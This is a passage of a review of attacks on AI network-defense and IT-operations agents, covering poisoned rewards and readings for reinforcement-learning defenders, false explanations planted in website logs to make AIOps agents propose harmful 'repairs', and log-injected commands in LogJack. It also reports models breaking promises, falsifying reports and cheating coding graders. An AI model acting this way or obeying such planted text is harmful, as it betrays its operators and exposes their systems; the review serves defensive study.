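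| Short list of nodes, white-box | Read the model; falsify two chosen nodes as infected and two as clean | Fewer than half as many nodes preserved as without an attack |
| Short list, black-box | Train a substitute model on the same network; falsify the same few nodes | Only slightly weaker than the white-box version |
| Short list, with the best plan known | Know the sequence of actions the defender should end up learning | Stronger than the versions without that knowledge, especially against DDQN |
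| Short list, first three steps of each episode | As in the white-box or black-box version, but for less time | Weaker, but still effective |

The black-box result is the most relevant to real attacks, because a real attacker is unlikely to have a copy of the defender's model. The attacker could use a substitute model trained with DDQN to choose false readings that worked against an A3C defender, and vice versa. The attack was black-box only with respect to the model, since the attacker still knew the whole network and could falsify readings in every training episode.

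Han and colleagues also tried to make the defender take a particular wrong action, but this worked less well than keeping it from taking the right one. The experiments are therefore better evidence that attackers can sabotage a defender than that they can steer it. Sabotage is still serious when it lets an intruder take over most of the network, but it doesn't give attackers the precise control that reward poisoning allows in theory.

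### How a false reading becomes a false reward

A follow-up study gives the reward formula, which makes it possible to work through a single step. In Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, the defender gets −1 if a critical server falls or if it attempts an invalid action, such as isolating a node that is already isolated. Otherwise the reward at step t is:

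r_t = 1 − α · (U_t / |N|) · β^t − C_t · r_c · β^t − M · r_m

- U_t is the number of nodes that the critical server can't reach after the step, and |N| is the number of nodes in the network.
- C_t is the number of newly compromised nodes, and r_c is the penalty for each.
- M is 1 if the defender migrated the server and 0 if it didn't, and r_m is the cost of migrating.
- α, which is at least 1, sets the weight on lost connections. β, also at least 1, makes losses more expensive as the episode goes on, which encourages the defender to finish quickly.

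Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 nodes, α and β are both 1, and r_c is 0.2. One node is infected. Isolating it would stop the attack but cut off five nodes, the infected one and four that connect through it. Waiting would keep everything connected but let the attacker take one more node.

| Defender's action | What the readings show | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | The truth: no new infection | 1 − 5/100 | 0.95 |
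| Isolate | A clean node falsely reported as infected | 1 − 5/100 − 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Wait | The truth: one new infection | 1 − 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Wait | The new infection hidden | 1 − 0 | 1.00 |

With accurate readings, isolating earns a reward of 0.95 and waiting earns 0.80. A single false infection report lowers the reward for isolating to 0.75, so the correct action looks worse than waiting. Hiding the new infection has the same effect by raising the reward for waiting to 1.00, because waiting then appears harmless. With both kinds of false reading, waiting earns 1.00 and isolating earns 0.75, even though the reward rule is intact and the defender applies it correctly.

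The timing of a false report matters too. If β were 1.1, the penalty for the same false infection would be 0.32 at step five instead of 0.2.

In principle, the defender could still learn from later outcomes. If it waits and the critical server eventually falls, it gets a −1 and should become less likely to wait. But this is difficult if its readings along the way showed a clean network, because it has no way to connect the loss to an infection that never appeared in them.

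The table also leaves out the effect of false readings on the defender's next action. The defender chooses that action based on the readings, so falsifying them changes what it does as well as the reward it receives. In preliminary tests, Han and colleagues compared four methods: tampering with about 5% of rewards, falsifying readings at random, falsifying them to minimize the reward, and falsifying them to make the best next action less likely. The last worked best, so they used it for the rest of the 2019 study.

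### An attacker who sees only part of the network

The 2019 network had 100 nodes and 172 links. The defender saw all of it, while the attacker could see either 34 nodes and 46 links or 51 nodes and 80 links. The attacker could spread only over links it knew about, so its view also limited the damage it could do by ordinary means. Without tampering, the best defense preserved 92 nodes when the attacker had the smaller view and 82 when it had the larger one.

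The attacker chose its false readings with its own DDQN model, which it trained on the part of the network it could see. The attacker could hide infections on only two nodes and fake them on four, six or eight others. At each step it could add either one false reading of each kind or two of each.

The attack still worked in a significant share of runs against both DDQN and A3C, causing the defender to preserve fewer nodes or lose the critical server. Attackers who saw more of the network generally did better, probably because their substitute model was closer to the defender's. Han and colleagues conclude that keeping the defender's model secret isn't an effective protection.

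More tampering per step didn't always do more damage. When the attacker could fake infections on six nodes, one false reading of each kind per step was more harmful than two of each. According to the researchers, this is probably because an attacker with a short list of nodes can spread its false readings over more steps if it uses fewer at a time. An owner who looks only for steps with many suspicious readings could therefore miss the more harmful attack.

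Both studies also tested a countermeasure. In 2018, Han and colleagues raised positive rewards by 5%, up to a maximum of 1, whenever the defender had chosen its action deliberately rather than at random. They reasoned that early in an attack the defender still mostly prefers the right actions, so a small bonus would help it keep choosing them. This made DDQN much less vulnerable to a white-box attacker with a short list of nodes, though they called the results preliminary. It wouldn't protect the defender in the worked example, because the reward of 0.75 would only rise to about 0.79. The method didn't work well on the larger network.

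Their 2019 replacement is called the "inversion defence". The name has nothing to do with goal inversion. It refers to running the attacker's calculation backward in order to undo the false readings. The attacker looks for changes that make the defender's best action look worse, so the countermeasure looks for changes that make it look better:

1. Take the readings as they arrive and find the action that the model currently rates highest.
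2. Flip each node's status in turn, from infected to clean or the reverse, and see how the rating of that action changes.
3. Keep the flips that raise the rating most, up to an assumed number of false readings.
4. Train on the corrected record, either alone or alongside the original.

Han and colleagues tested this method against the strongest attack in the study, which used the larger view, eight nodes to fake, two to hide, and two false readings of each kind per step. The share of runs in which the defender lost the critical server fell from almost 100% to under 30% on average. The method helped whether the defender assumed one, two or three false readings of each kind, so the defender didn't need to know the exact number. Without an attack, the method usually did no harm, and in the DDQN runs where it did, the defender preserved only one node fewer.

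That's a big improvement, but the defender is hardly safe if it might lose its most important server in more than a quarter of runs. Training also became much slower, because the countermeasure has to check all 100 nodes while the attacker checks only its short list.

A more basic worry is that the countermeasure relies on the model under attack to decide which readings are false. If a false reading has already changed which action the model rates highest, step 2 will look for "corrections" that support the wrong action. The results suggest that this didn't happen often enough to ruin the method. But none of the test scenarios included an attacker who knew about the countermeasure and tried to cause this failure, and the 2018 paper notes that many defenses for machine learning have failed against attackers who adapt to them.

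### Poisoning with ordinary traffic

In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) doubted that anyone could falsify these readings in a real network. They worked at MITRE, which runs research centers for the US government, and at the National Security Agency. They criticized both Han studies for letting the attacker alter rewards or observations directly. A network defender's observations come from logs and traffic records, and the network's owner can use cryptography to protect their integrity. An attacker strong enough to defeat that protection, they argued, would be unlikely to start by manipulating the AI.

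They are probably right about most of the network, but less so about the machines that the attacker already holds. Cryptography can show which machine sent a report and that nobody changed it on the way, but not whether the report was accurate when it was sent. When the 2018 attacker had a short list of nodes and didn't know the defender's best plan, it hid infections only on machines it had held from the start. Hiding those infections requires no tampering with other machines' logs. It is harder to justify assuming that the attacker could fake infections on clean machines.

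Molina-Markham and colleagues proposed a different attack, in which the attacker acts on compromised machines to make the system record accurate but misleading data, without altering the logs directly. They built a simulator called FARLAND to study this. It includes "gray" agents that behave like ordinary users, so an attacker can hide among normal activity or imitate it.

The test network had ten nodes. The defender received counts of events on each machine, such as file transfers, web requests, remote logins, signs of scanning and various failures. It could isolate a machine or move it into a honey network, a fake environment that traps an intruder. The defender earned a larger reward for trapping the attacker than for isolating it, and was penalized for acting against benign machines.

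Against an ordinary data thief, the best-tuned defender earned an average reward close to 1 by letting the thief steal fake data in the honey network. When the researchers let the thief mix in actions that resembled normal use, the defender never learned a suitable policy, and the thief got the real data most of the time.

This attacker needed control of some machines inside the network. It didn't control the network controller or switches, and it needed no access to the defender's model, rewards or logs. That makes it the most realistic of the training-time attacks described here, but it is also one of the less thoroughly tested, since the published example covers one learning algorithm on one tiny network. Some defenders in the study also did badly without any deception because of poor settings, so better tuning might have helped against the deceptive attacker too.

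Molina-Markham and colleagues also sketched how an attacker could go from confusing a defender to steering it. The attacker would first work out which observations would push the defender toward the desired policy, then use a probabilistic model of the network to infer which actions were most likely to produce them. They left the full investigation to future work, so their experiment shows only that an attacker can confuse the defender.

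*WIP*, Burbano's description of work in progress, addresses steering more directly. Burbano asks how an attacker who has already compromised part of an autonomous defense agent could use the rest of it to reach the attacker's own goals. Burbano aims to identify which components would give an attacker the most leverage, so that owners know what to protect first. The attacker is assumed to have more access than in Molina-Markham and colleagues' work, and the description gives no results yet.

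### Attackers that practice

An attacker might not have to corrupt anything if the defender has learned to beat only one opponent. Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021), in *Network Defense is Not a Game*, argue that this is a general problem with training defenders in simulators. Unlike the rules of chess, the attacker's methods, the network and the owner's priorities all change, so a high score against one scripted attacker is weak evidence that the defender will stop the next. They warn against using reinforcement learning for network defense without strong protection against attacks on the AI itself.

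Most defenders are still tested against scripted attackers. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, August 2026) describes tests against an attacker that could practice. The attacker used three language models. The first summarized the logs of earlier attacks, the second proposed a new strategy, and the third turned the strategy into code. The code ran against a trained defender in a simulator, and the result became the reward for the second model, a fairly small one with seven billion parameters.

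Over many rounds, the attacker became much better at beating that particular defender. The tests covered five defenders. Four were in CAGE 4, a simulated military network and a successor to CAGE 2, and one was in another simulator, CyberWheel. The scores are the defender's rewards, so a lower score means the defender did worse.

| Defender | Score against the standard scripted attacker | Score against the trained attacker |
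|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4, graph-based | −202 | −2,084 |
| CAGE 4, hierarchical, first version | −133 | −850 |
| CAGE 4, hierarchical, second version | −941 | −2,242 |
| CAGE 4, independent agents | −171 | −1,717 |
| CyberWheel | 4,575 | 36 |

Masukawa and colleagues report an average loss of 628% in CAGE 4. The figure is less precise than it sounds because it depends on how close to zero each defender's score was before the attack. Still, three of the four defenders did at least six times worse under attack, and the fourth did more than twice as badly.

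The CyberWheel figure needs more careful interpretation because the defender earns its reward largely by luring the attacker onto decoys. The trained attacker learned to give up on a machine after repeated failures, which is a simple way to avoid decoys, and the defender lost nearly all of its reward. An ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker with no language model pushed the score even lower, to −66. Against the CAGE 4 defenders, though, that simpler attacker was far less effective than the language models.

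These attacks were not goal inversion, because the attacker used only the actions available to any intruder in the simulator and didn't falsify rewards or readings. It also couldn't see the simulator's hidden information, such as which machines were decoys. But it needed thousands of practice runs against the exact defender it would later face. A company would notice thousands of intrusions, but an attacker might get the same practice by buying the product and running it in a private lab. Freezing the defender's policy makes it immune to poisoned rewards but doesn't help against this attack. It may even make the attack easier, since the defender in the lab will behave just like the one in service.

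The tests matter for goal inversion mainly because they show that a good score proves little. If a defender fails against new combinations of ordinary actions, there is little reason to trust it against an opponent that is also trying to deceive it. In *SoK*, a review of deep reinforcement learning for security, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that moving such agents from laboratory simulations to real environments can introduce many problems. Masukawa and colleagues cite the same review as finding that one of the field's most common testing mistakes is using attackers that never adapt.

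### What changes on a more realistic network

A September 2026 experiment gives some idea of how much the simulations leave out. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained defenders in a simulator, then put them in charge of 37 virtual machines on a cyber range, a practice network run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The machines ran real operating systems and monitoring software with hundreds of published detection rules. Simulated employees sent emails, opened files and logged in remotely, while an automated attacker spent two hours trying to break into machines.

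Nobody tried to deceive the defenders, but the detection rules still produced false alerts. For each type of attack activity that the defenders tracked, the chance of a false alert was about 3.3% per time step with the employees present and 1.7% without them. With a check every 30 seconds, a 3.3% chance means roughly eight false alerts of each type in two hours. The detector in the 2018 study produced no false alerts until the attack began.

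The defenders could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network, and both actions cost points according to how much the organization needed the machine. Compromised machines cost points too. These were the average costs against an attacker that took the fastest route to its target, with employees present:

| Defender | Cost of compromises | Cost of the defender's own actions | Total |
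|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Human operators | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |
| Learning agent trained with false alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| Simple rule: respond to every alert | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Learning agent trained without false alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |

The last agent was the best at stopping the intruder, but its runs had by far the most damage. The total was over four times that of an unopposed attacker, and almost 90% of it came from the agent's own actions. The simulated employees' ordinary work doubled the total, which was 6,307 without them.

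Including false alerts in training helped a lot, even though the training rate was only 1%, lower than on the range. But the agent trained this way still did worse than doing nothing. On these averages, compromises would have to cost about 3.4 times as much for it to break even. Against a second attacker that explored more widely, it did better than doing nothing, with a total cost of 8,597 compared with 10,875. The human operators' total against that attacker was only 2,875, mainly because they were better at ignoring false alerts. There were only five operators, so the exact figures are imprecise, but the gap is large.

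The exploring attacker also came close to goal inversion by accident. It started on a machine that the defenders could neither monitor nor disconnect. From there it scanned employees' computers and tried to connect to them, but often failed to take them over. The scans set off alerts about those computers, and Nyberg and colleagues note that the defender could do little except block connections in that part of the network, which had drawbacks. The attacker needed only a foothold from which it could send traffic to the computers, not access to them, the monitoring system or the agent. An attacker who did this on purpose could presumably choose which computers the alerts were about.

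*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under the expected conditions, adding a gate (an extra check before disruptive actions) can't increase the rate at which harmless activity triggers those actions. The paper says this is not a worst-case guarantee if someone manipulates the telemetry arbitrarily or poisons the training.

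Judged against the range experiment, the Han results may be too pessimistic because each node's condition was a single bit, so one false reading erased everything the defender knew about that node. A real security team has several sources of evidence about a machine, and an attacker would have to make them agree. The results may also be too optimistic because the simulation had no false alarms apart from those the attacker created. On the range, real detection rules produced enough false evidence to cause serious mistakes without an attacker planting any of it.

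Another limitation is that even the larger Han network is small by company standards. It also ran in an emulator with a simplified attacker. Nyberg and colleagues found only a few earlier studies that both trained and tested learning defenders on more realistic computer networks, and all of those networks had fewer than ten machines. Most of the studies also assumed a fixed network, so adding a server would mean retraining the defender. It is unknown whether two false readings would matter as much among 10,000 machines. Each reading would be a smaller share of the defender's information, but an attacker would also have many more machines to choose from.

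For poisoning, the biggest gap between the simulations and reality may be the attacker's access to training. The Han attackers interfered in every training episode, and even the time-limited ones poisoned the first three steps of each. Defenders mostly train in simulators, partly because more realistic training is too slow. In FARLAND, five million training steps came to about 120,000 episodes. An episode on emulated machines took around ten minutes with ten nodes, so running that many one after another would take more than two years. An intruder in the company's network can't influence training in a simulator elsewhere. It could poison only what the defender learns after deployment, and none of these experiments measured how many poisoned incidents it would take to undo a well-trained policy.

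An attacker can mislead even an agent with a fixed policy by giving it false evidence when it makes a decision. The agents on the Swedish range had fixed policies, and a few misleading alerts made them disconnect healthy machines.

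## Can false evidence redirect a language-model agent without retraining it?

A deployed language-model agent usually has no live reward to poison, so an attacker has to manipulate what the agent reads, such as alerts, logs or the output of its own commands. False evidence in these inputs can change the agent's conclusions about what has gone wrong, what would fix it, or what counts as a fix.

The main experiment on false evidence targeted AIOps (AI for IT operations) agents that keep websites running. When a site fails, the agent looks for the cause and then recommends or carries out a repair. Dario Pasquini, who led the research, said in CyberWire's podcast episode *Attack of the automated ops* (2025) that these agents have administrator powers, such as installing software and changing how a network routes its traffic.

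*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports that an attacker got such agents to choose a harmful "repair" in 90% of trials. The attacker had only an outside user's access to the website and didn't know which model or agent it used.

These agents keep a service available and are not security products. Pasquini and colleagues argue that their techniques "readily transfer" to agents in security operations centers, which also read logs and network records, but they leave testing this to future research. This is plausible because the inputs are similar. However, a security agent might be harder to mislead because it routinely investigates hostile text.

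### How an outsider plants a diagnosis

In general terms, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker scans the website from outside to learn which programs it runs, and often which versions. The attacker then picks a harmful change, such as returning to an old version of a program with a known security hole.
2. A language model writes a short false explanation. It gives a plausible cause for errors that the attacker is about to create, along with a "repair" that seems to follow from that cause.
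3. The attacker's software sends the website malformed requests with the false explanation in the parts that a visitor controls. When the website logs these failed requests, the explanation enters its telemetry, meaning its logs, measurements and request traces.
4. The burst of errors sets off an alert, which starts the agent. In the main trials this took more than 100 errors within 60 seconds.
5. The agent reads the telemetry, finds an explanation that fits the alert and submits the harmful repair. If a person or another program applies it, the attacker can break in through the new hole.

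The attacker creates both the symptom and the explanation, so it's easy to make them match.

The attacker doesn't need to forge a log, because the log correctly records that a visitor sent some text, and only the text is false. Cryptographic protection of the logs would therefore not reveal anything wrong. The same is true of Molina-Markham and colleagues' attack on learning defenders, but that attacker needed control of machines inside the network, while this one only has to send web requests.

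Pasquini and colleagues describe in detail one attack on a simulated social network. The agent began by measuring network errors, dropped packets and memory use. At its fifth step it opened the web server's logs, where the false explanation appeared inside an error message about a user who didn't exist. There is no reason for a genuine message of that kind to contain advice on repairing the server, but the agent accepted both the explanation and the advice.

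The agent also looked up the exact version of the server software, which the planted text hadn't mentioned, and included it in the diagnosis. The researchers often saw agents do this. Such additions make the attack harder to catch, because the final report combines a false cause with accurate internal details that an outsider wouldn't be expected to know.

### What happened in 180 trials

The trials used AIOpsLab, a benchmark from Microsoft that includes working online services. Pasquini and colleagues attacked all three of its applications: a social network (SocialNet), an online shop (AstronomyShop) and a booking site (HotelReservation). They tested two agent designs, ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and Flash, which also supervises the workflow and can take past failures into account. Each design ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

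The attacker had three possible goals: adding a software source they control, downgrading a program to a vulnerable version, or weakening a security setting. That makes 36 combinations, and the researchers ran each one five times on freshly installed machines.

A trial counted as a success if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. Another model, o4-mini, made the comparison, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 trials they checked by hand. The success rate doesn't measure how often an attacker would get in, because that also depends on whether anyone applies the repair.

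An extended version of the paper (2025) lists the results for every combination. Added up by agent and application, they are:

| Agent | SocialNet | AstronomyShop | HotelReservation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with GPT-4o | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 43 of 45 (96%) |
| Flash with GPT-4o | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 43 of 45 (96%) |
| ReAct with GPT-4.1 | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 39 of 45 (87%) |
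| Flash with GPT-4.1 | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 37 of 45 (82%) |

The total is 162 of 180, or 90%, though other counts differ slightly. *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?* gives an average of 89.2%, which comes from an earlier draft. Koetzle and Pasquini wrote this summary for RSAC, the security-conference company whose lab led the research. It gives 82% for the strongest agent, Flash with GPT-4.1. The conference paper's analysis of failures covers 20 failed trials instead of 18. The overall rates are all close to 90%, so the differences don't affect the conclusion.

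In AstronomyShop, the agents chose the attacker's repair in 55 of 60 trials, even though 100 requests produced only about 5.5 records containing the planted text.

The attack didn't depend on one kind of alert. When the alert was for failed logins, Flash with GPT-4.1 chose the harmful repair in all ten trials on SocialNet. When the same agent ran on a schedule, with no alert to start it, it chose the harmful repair in 11 of 15 trials across the three applications.

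Pasquini and colleagues found that the attack's success rate fell from 96% with GPT-4o to 84% with GPT-4.1, and they conclude that smarter models are safer. The numbers are small, but GPT-4.1's advantage seems to have come mostly from ignoring text that was already damaged. In HotelReservation, the attacker could get text only into traces of requested web addresses, where the encoding of spaces and punctuation garbled it. GPT-4.1 accepted the planted repair in 21 of 30 trials there, compared with 28 for GPT-4o. In the other two applications, where the attacker had more places to put readable text, GPT-4.1 accepted the repair in 55 of 60 trials and GPT-4o in 58.

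Even the lowest success rate in the table, 9 in 15 (60%), would be enough for a patient attacker. An attacker who tried three times would succeed at least once about 94% of the time, assuming that the attempts are independent and that nobody responds to a failed one.

### Why the rate may not carry over

The applications in these trials had no real faults. The attacker had created the errors that the agent was investigating, so the only alternative to the false explanation was the true one, that somebody was sending junk requests. In a real outage, there would also be evidence of an actual fault.

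The agents also performed poorly without an attacker. In a separate test, the researchers gave Flash with GPT-4.1 a set of 12 tasks with genuine faults and ran each task three times. The agent succeeded in 18 of the 36 runs. It failed all nine runs of the tasks that asked it to analyze a fault rather than detect, locate or repair one. An agent that rarely finds the true cause may be especially likely to accept one that somebody supplies. If so, models that are better at diagnosis might resist the attack better, but that's an untested guess.

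The published success rates also cover only two older models, a GPT-4o version from August 2024 and a GPT-4.1 version from April 2025. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still cited the attack in November 2026 as evidence that manipulated telemetry can steer AIOps agents. The citation adds no new measurement, so the 90% figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate for current models. The finding that outsiders can get text in front of these agents is more lasting, because it depends on how websites keep logs, not on which model reads them.

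### Evidence instead of orders

Before they settled on false explanations, Pasquini and colleagues tried ordinary prompt injection, which hardly ever worked.

They then compared the two methods formally, using SocialNet and the ReAct agent with GPT-4o, one of the easiest combinations to attack. They took ten stock phrases from public sources, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions or to play a character without rules, and added the harmful repair to each. They ran each version three times, and none succeeded. The agent recognized the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures in 53.6% of cases, ignored the text in 42.9%, and ran out of steps in the remaining 3.6%. The false explanations had succeeded in all 15 trials on the same combination.

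The comparison is a little unfair to prompt injection. Many of the stock phrases were written to trick chatbots, and a request to play a villain looks absurd in a server log. A more carefully written order might have done better. Still, the result shows that a model can be good at rejecting suspicious orders and bad at rejecting false evidence. Software that screens text for prompt injection mostly missed the false explanations as well. (A later section covers such filters, along with AIOpsShield, the researchers' own countermeasure.)

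The extended version explains the difference as one of meaning. Ordinary injection tries to replace the agent's task, whereas a false explanation keeps the task but changes the information the agent uses to carry it out. This suggests that telling an agent more firmly to stick to its task wouldn't help much, because it already is.

The boundary isn't sharp, however. The planted text recommends an action as well as describing a cause, and Pasquini himself called the method a tailored form of indirect prompt injection when CyberWire interviewed him. ("Indirect" means that the text reaches the model through material it reads, not from its user.)

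### Is it really reward hacking?

Pasquini and colleagues call their method adversarial reward-hacking. In the interview, Pasquini explained ordinary reward hacking with a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for the amount of dust it collects. The robot could drop dust back on the floor and collect it again, scoring well without cleaning the house. The designers left that shortcut open by accident, whereas in the adversarial version an attacker deliberately creates one by supplying an answer that lets the agent skip the rest of the telemetry.

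The analogy fits in that the agent keeps its assigned task and the harmful action looks like a good way to complete it. It also fits the finding that downgrading a program, which the researchers considered the most natural-looking repair, worked best. But this evidence is weak, because downgrades succeeded in 56 of 60 trials and the other two goals succeeded in 53 each.

But this attack changes no numerical reward, and the agent doesn't learn anything from it. The robot gets points for collecting the same dust twice, whereas the AIOps agent gets none. The agent's repair wouldn't have removed the cause of the alert either, because the attacker's requests were producing the errors. A human engineer who believed the same log entry would make the same mistake, and few people would call that reward hacking. The attack is more like the false readings that misled simulated network defenders than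 like reward poisoning.

The name also implies that the attack works because the agent is so eager to finish that it accepts an easy explanation. The trials don't test this, and the agent may simply have trusted its logs. Planting false explanations that take different amounts of work to confirm could help settle the question. If eagerness is the cause, the explanations that take more work should mislead the agent less often.

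An attacker could bring the method closer to real reward hacking if they stopped sending the requests that cause the alert once the harmful repair was in place. The alert would then clear, and the repair would seem to have worked. The trials didn't test this because they judged only the repair that the agent proposed.

### False claims about the grader

An attacker could also lie about what counts as success. Some models act on what they believe a grader, the automated process that scores their work, will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how much these beliefs affect models' behavior by giving them false ones.

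The researchers trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The conflict is necessary because a model trained only on the grader's preferences may generalize them to everyone else. When the model can't satisfy both the grader and the leadership, its behavior shows which one it follows.

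In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
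|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended far more on its beliefs about the grader. A second test, in which the model could achieve its goal by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

The late version broke its promise close to 87% of the time even before it had learned from any of the documents, so the false belief added little. The opposite belief, that the grader rewards honesty, made the model behave much better. The test therefore shows that good behavior can depend on a belief about the grader, but not that a false claim can corrupt a well-behaved model. Where behavior does depend on such a belief, an attacker who undermined the belief might also undermine the behavior.

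How much a model depends on such beliefs varies with its training. Højmark and colleagues also tested two open models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat. In a test of coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted an average of 86 percentage points toward the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

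For a security agent, the equivalent might be a false claim that its owner scores it on how quickly alerts disappear. This is speculation, because the study tested coding and honesty, not network defense. The evidence that training increased the dependence on graders comes from a single training run. The study also created the false beliefs through additional training, which an outsider who can only get text into a log cannot provide.

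The researchers also stated the grader's preference in the prompt, which is closer to what an outsider could do, but the results were much less consistent. The o3 versions often ignored the statement unless the prompt also asked them to think about it. In rare cases, a model recognized the conflict as a test and deliberately went against the grader's preference.

A newer model, GPT-5.5, clearly shifted toward the grader's preference when the statement was in the developer's instructions, but only weakly when it was in the user's message. A log entry would normally reach an agent as the output of a tool, which the experiments didn't test. Developers generally want models to give tool output less authority than a user's message, so a stranger's claim about the grader may have even less effect there.

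## How often do models obey attacker text in logs?

Attackers write part of almost every security log, including the web addresses they request. Defenders can't ignore that text the way an email assistant can ignore messages from strangers, because it often shows what the attacker was trying to do. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) adds that attackers need no separate way to deliver the text, since systems log hostile traffic anyway, and that a single request can contain both an attack and the words meant to excuse it.

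Attacker text in logs can be long. *Log poisoning in AI agents* (Kerkhofs, 2026) reports a flaw in OpenClaw, an AI assistant, that let people write nearly 15 KB, or roughly 2,500 words of English, into its logs through the headers of a web connection.

A model that reads attacker text in a log can fail by running a planted command, or by dismissing a real attack because the log offers a harmless explanation for it. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often agents run planted commands, and Pandey and Bhujang measured how often a model dismisses real attacks.

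### Running a planted command

LogJack tests debugging agents, which read cloud logs to find faults and can run commands to fix them. These agents are similar to the AIOps agents in the previous section. Shah wrote 32 attack texts and placed them among realistic records in an Amazon cloud account. Twenty-six are meant to make the agent widen someone's permissions, send data out, change a setting or create new resources. The other six are meant to make it run code of the attacker's choosing, which is called remote code execution.

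The attacker texts vary in how well they blend into the logs. Some are openly written as orders. Others imitate a repair instruction from the company's own procedures, split a command across several lines, or hide one in structured data.

Shah gave each agent three tools for reading and two for running commands. The test software intercepted every command, so none took effect, and it ended the trial at the first dangerous one. Shah tested eight models five times on each text, for 160 trials per model, and also ran 50 trials per model on ten harmless records.

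| Model | Noticed the attack | Ran the planted command word for word | Ran any dangerous command | Ran the planted command after an instruction not to make repairs | Ran a dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 9% | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
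| Devstral 2 123B | 10% | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21% | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The wording of the planted text mattered a lot. GPT-4o did not follow one obvious order in any of five trials, but followed a disguised one in all five. The stock injections that failed in the AIOps study also looked like orders, whereas Shah's most effective texts looked like documentation. Devstral ran one planted command in every trial, and its stated reason was that the logs documented the solution.

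Six of the eight models attempted remote code execution at least once. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 29 of 30 trials each, and the two Claude models never did.

The simplest countermeasure was also very effective. Shah instructed the models to investigate and report without making repairs, and only Llama still ran planted commands at a worrying rate (30%). The instruction also stopped every dangerous command on the harmless records. But it gives up automatic repair, which is often the reason for having the agent, and a model can still disobey it, as Llama did. An agent with no tools for changing anything would be safer, and a later section covers such limits.

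Telling agents to carry out fixes directly had less predictable effects. GPT-4o's count of trials with attempted remote code execution rose from 22 to 28 out of 30, but Llama's count fell from 29 to 19.

Comparison with harmless records shows how much of the danger comes from the attacker. Some of these records describe a resolved incident and its repair steps, to test whether the agent will repeat them. Llama ran dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials on harmless records. Shah notes that an agent that executes whatever commands it finds in a log is dangerous even without an attacker.

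Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands slightly less often on the attack texts (15.6%) than on the harmless records (18%). But in 14 of its 25 dangerous trials on attack texts, it ran the exact command the attacker had written.

### Noticing an attack and acting anyway

Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 115 of the 160 attacks and never ran a planted command word for word. It still ran other dangerous commands in 31 trials, compared with none on the harmless records. According to Shah, the model came up with these commands itself while investigating or repairing the supposed fault. It could reject the attacker's repair while still relying on the attacker's account of what was broken.

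Shah concludes that detecting an attack and resisting it are separate abilities. That is probably right, but the totals don't prove it, because each model could have run dangerous commands only in trials where it missed the attack. Sonnet missed 45 attacks and ran dangerous commands in 31 trials, while Opus missed 32 and ran them in 25.

One case with Gemini 2.5 Pro is better evidence because the model recognized a planted command as suspicious and still ran part of it in the same trial. It removed the most obviously malicious part, an address for sending data to the attacker, then ran the rest, which changed a setting on a production system. It had apparently treated the command as a real repair with something malicious added, when the whole repair was false. An ordinary agent can write down a suspicion and still run the harmful command because nothing forces it to stop.

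The exact figures for dangerous commands are uncertain because Shah identified these commands with text patterns that nobody had validated, and some matches may have been reasonable steps in an investigation. The word-for-word column may understate how often the attacker succeeded, because it excludes even slightly reworded versions of the attacker's command.

### Dismissing a real attack

Pandey and Bhujang studied GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, without giving it the ability to run anything. It read log entries one at a time and either labeled each entry, summarized it or recommended a response. Each test used 200 entries, 120 of which recorded attacks, such as attempts to guess passwords or slip commands into a database query. The researchers planted text in each of those 120 entries, in a field that an outsider could write to.

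They tried four kinds of text:

- **Direct override**: a plain order to disregard the model's instructions.
- **False authority**: a claim that a security administrator has already approved the activity.
- **Forged structure**: formatting that imitates the end of the log, followed by a made-up official verdict.
- **Obfuscation**: an order made to look like encoded or machine-generated text.

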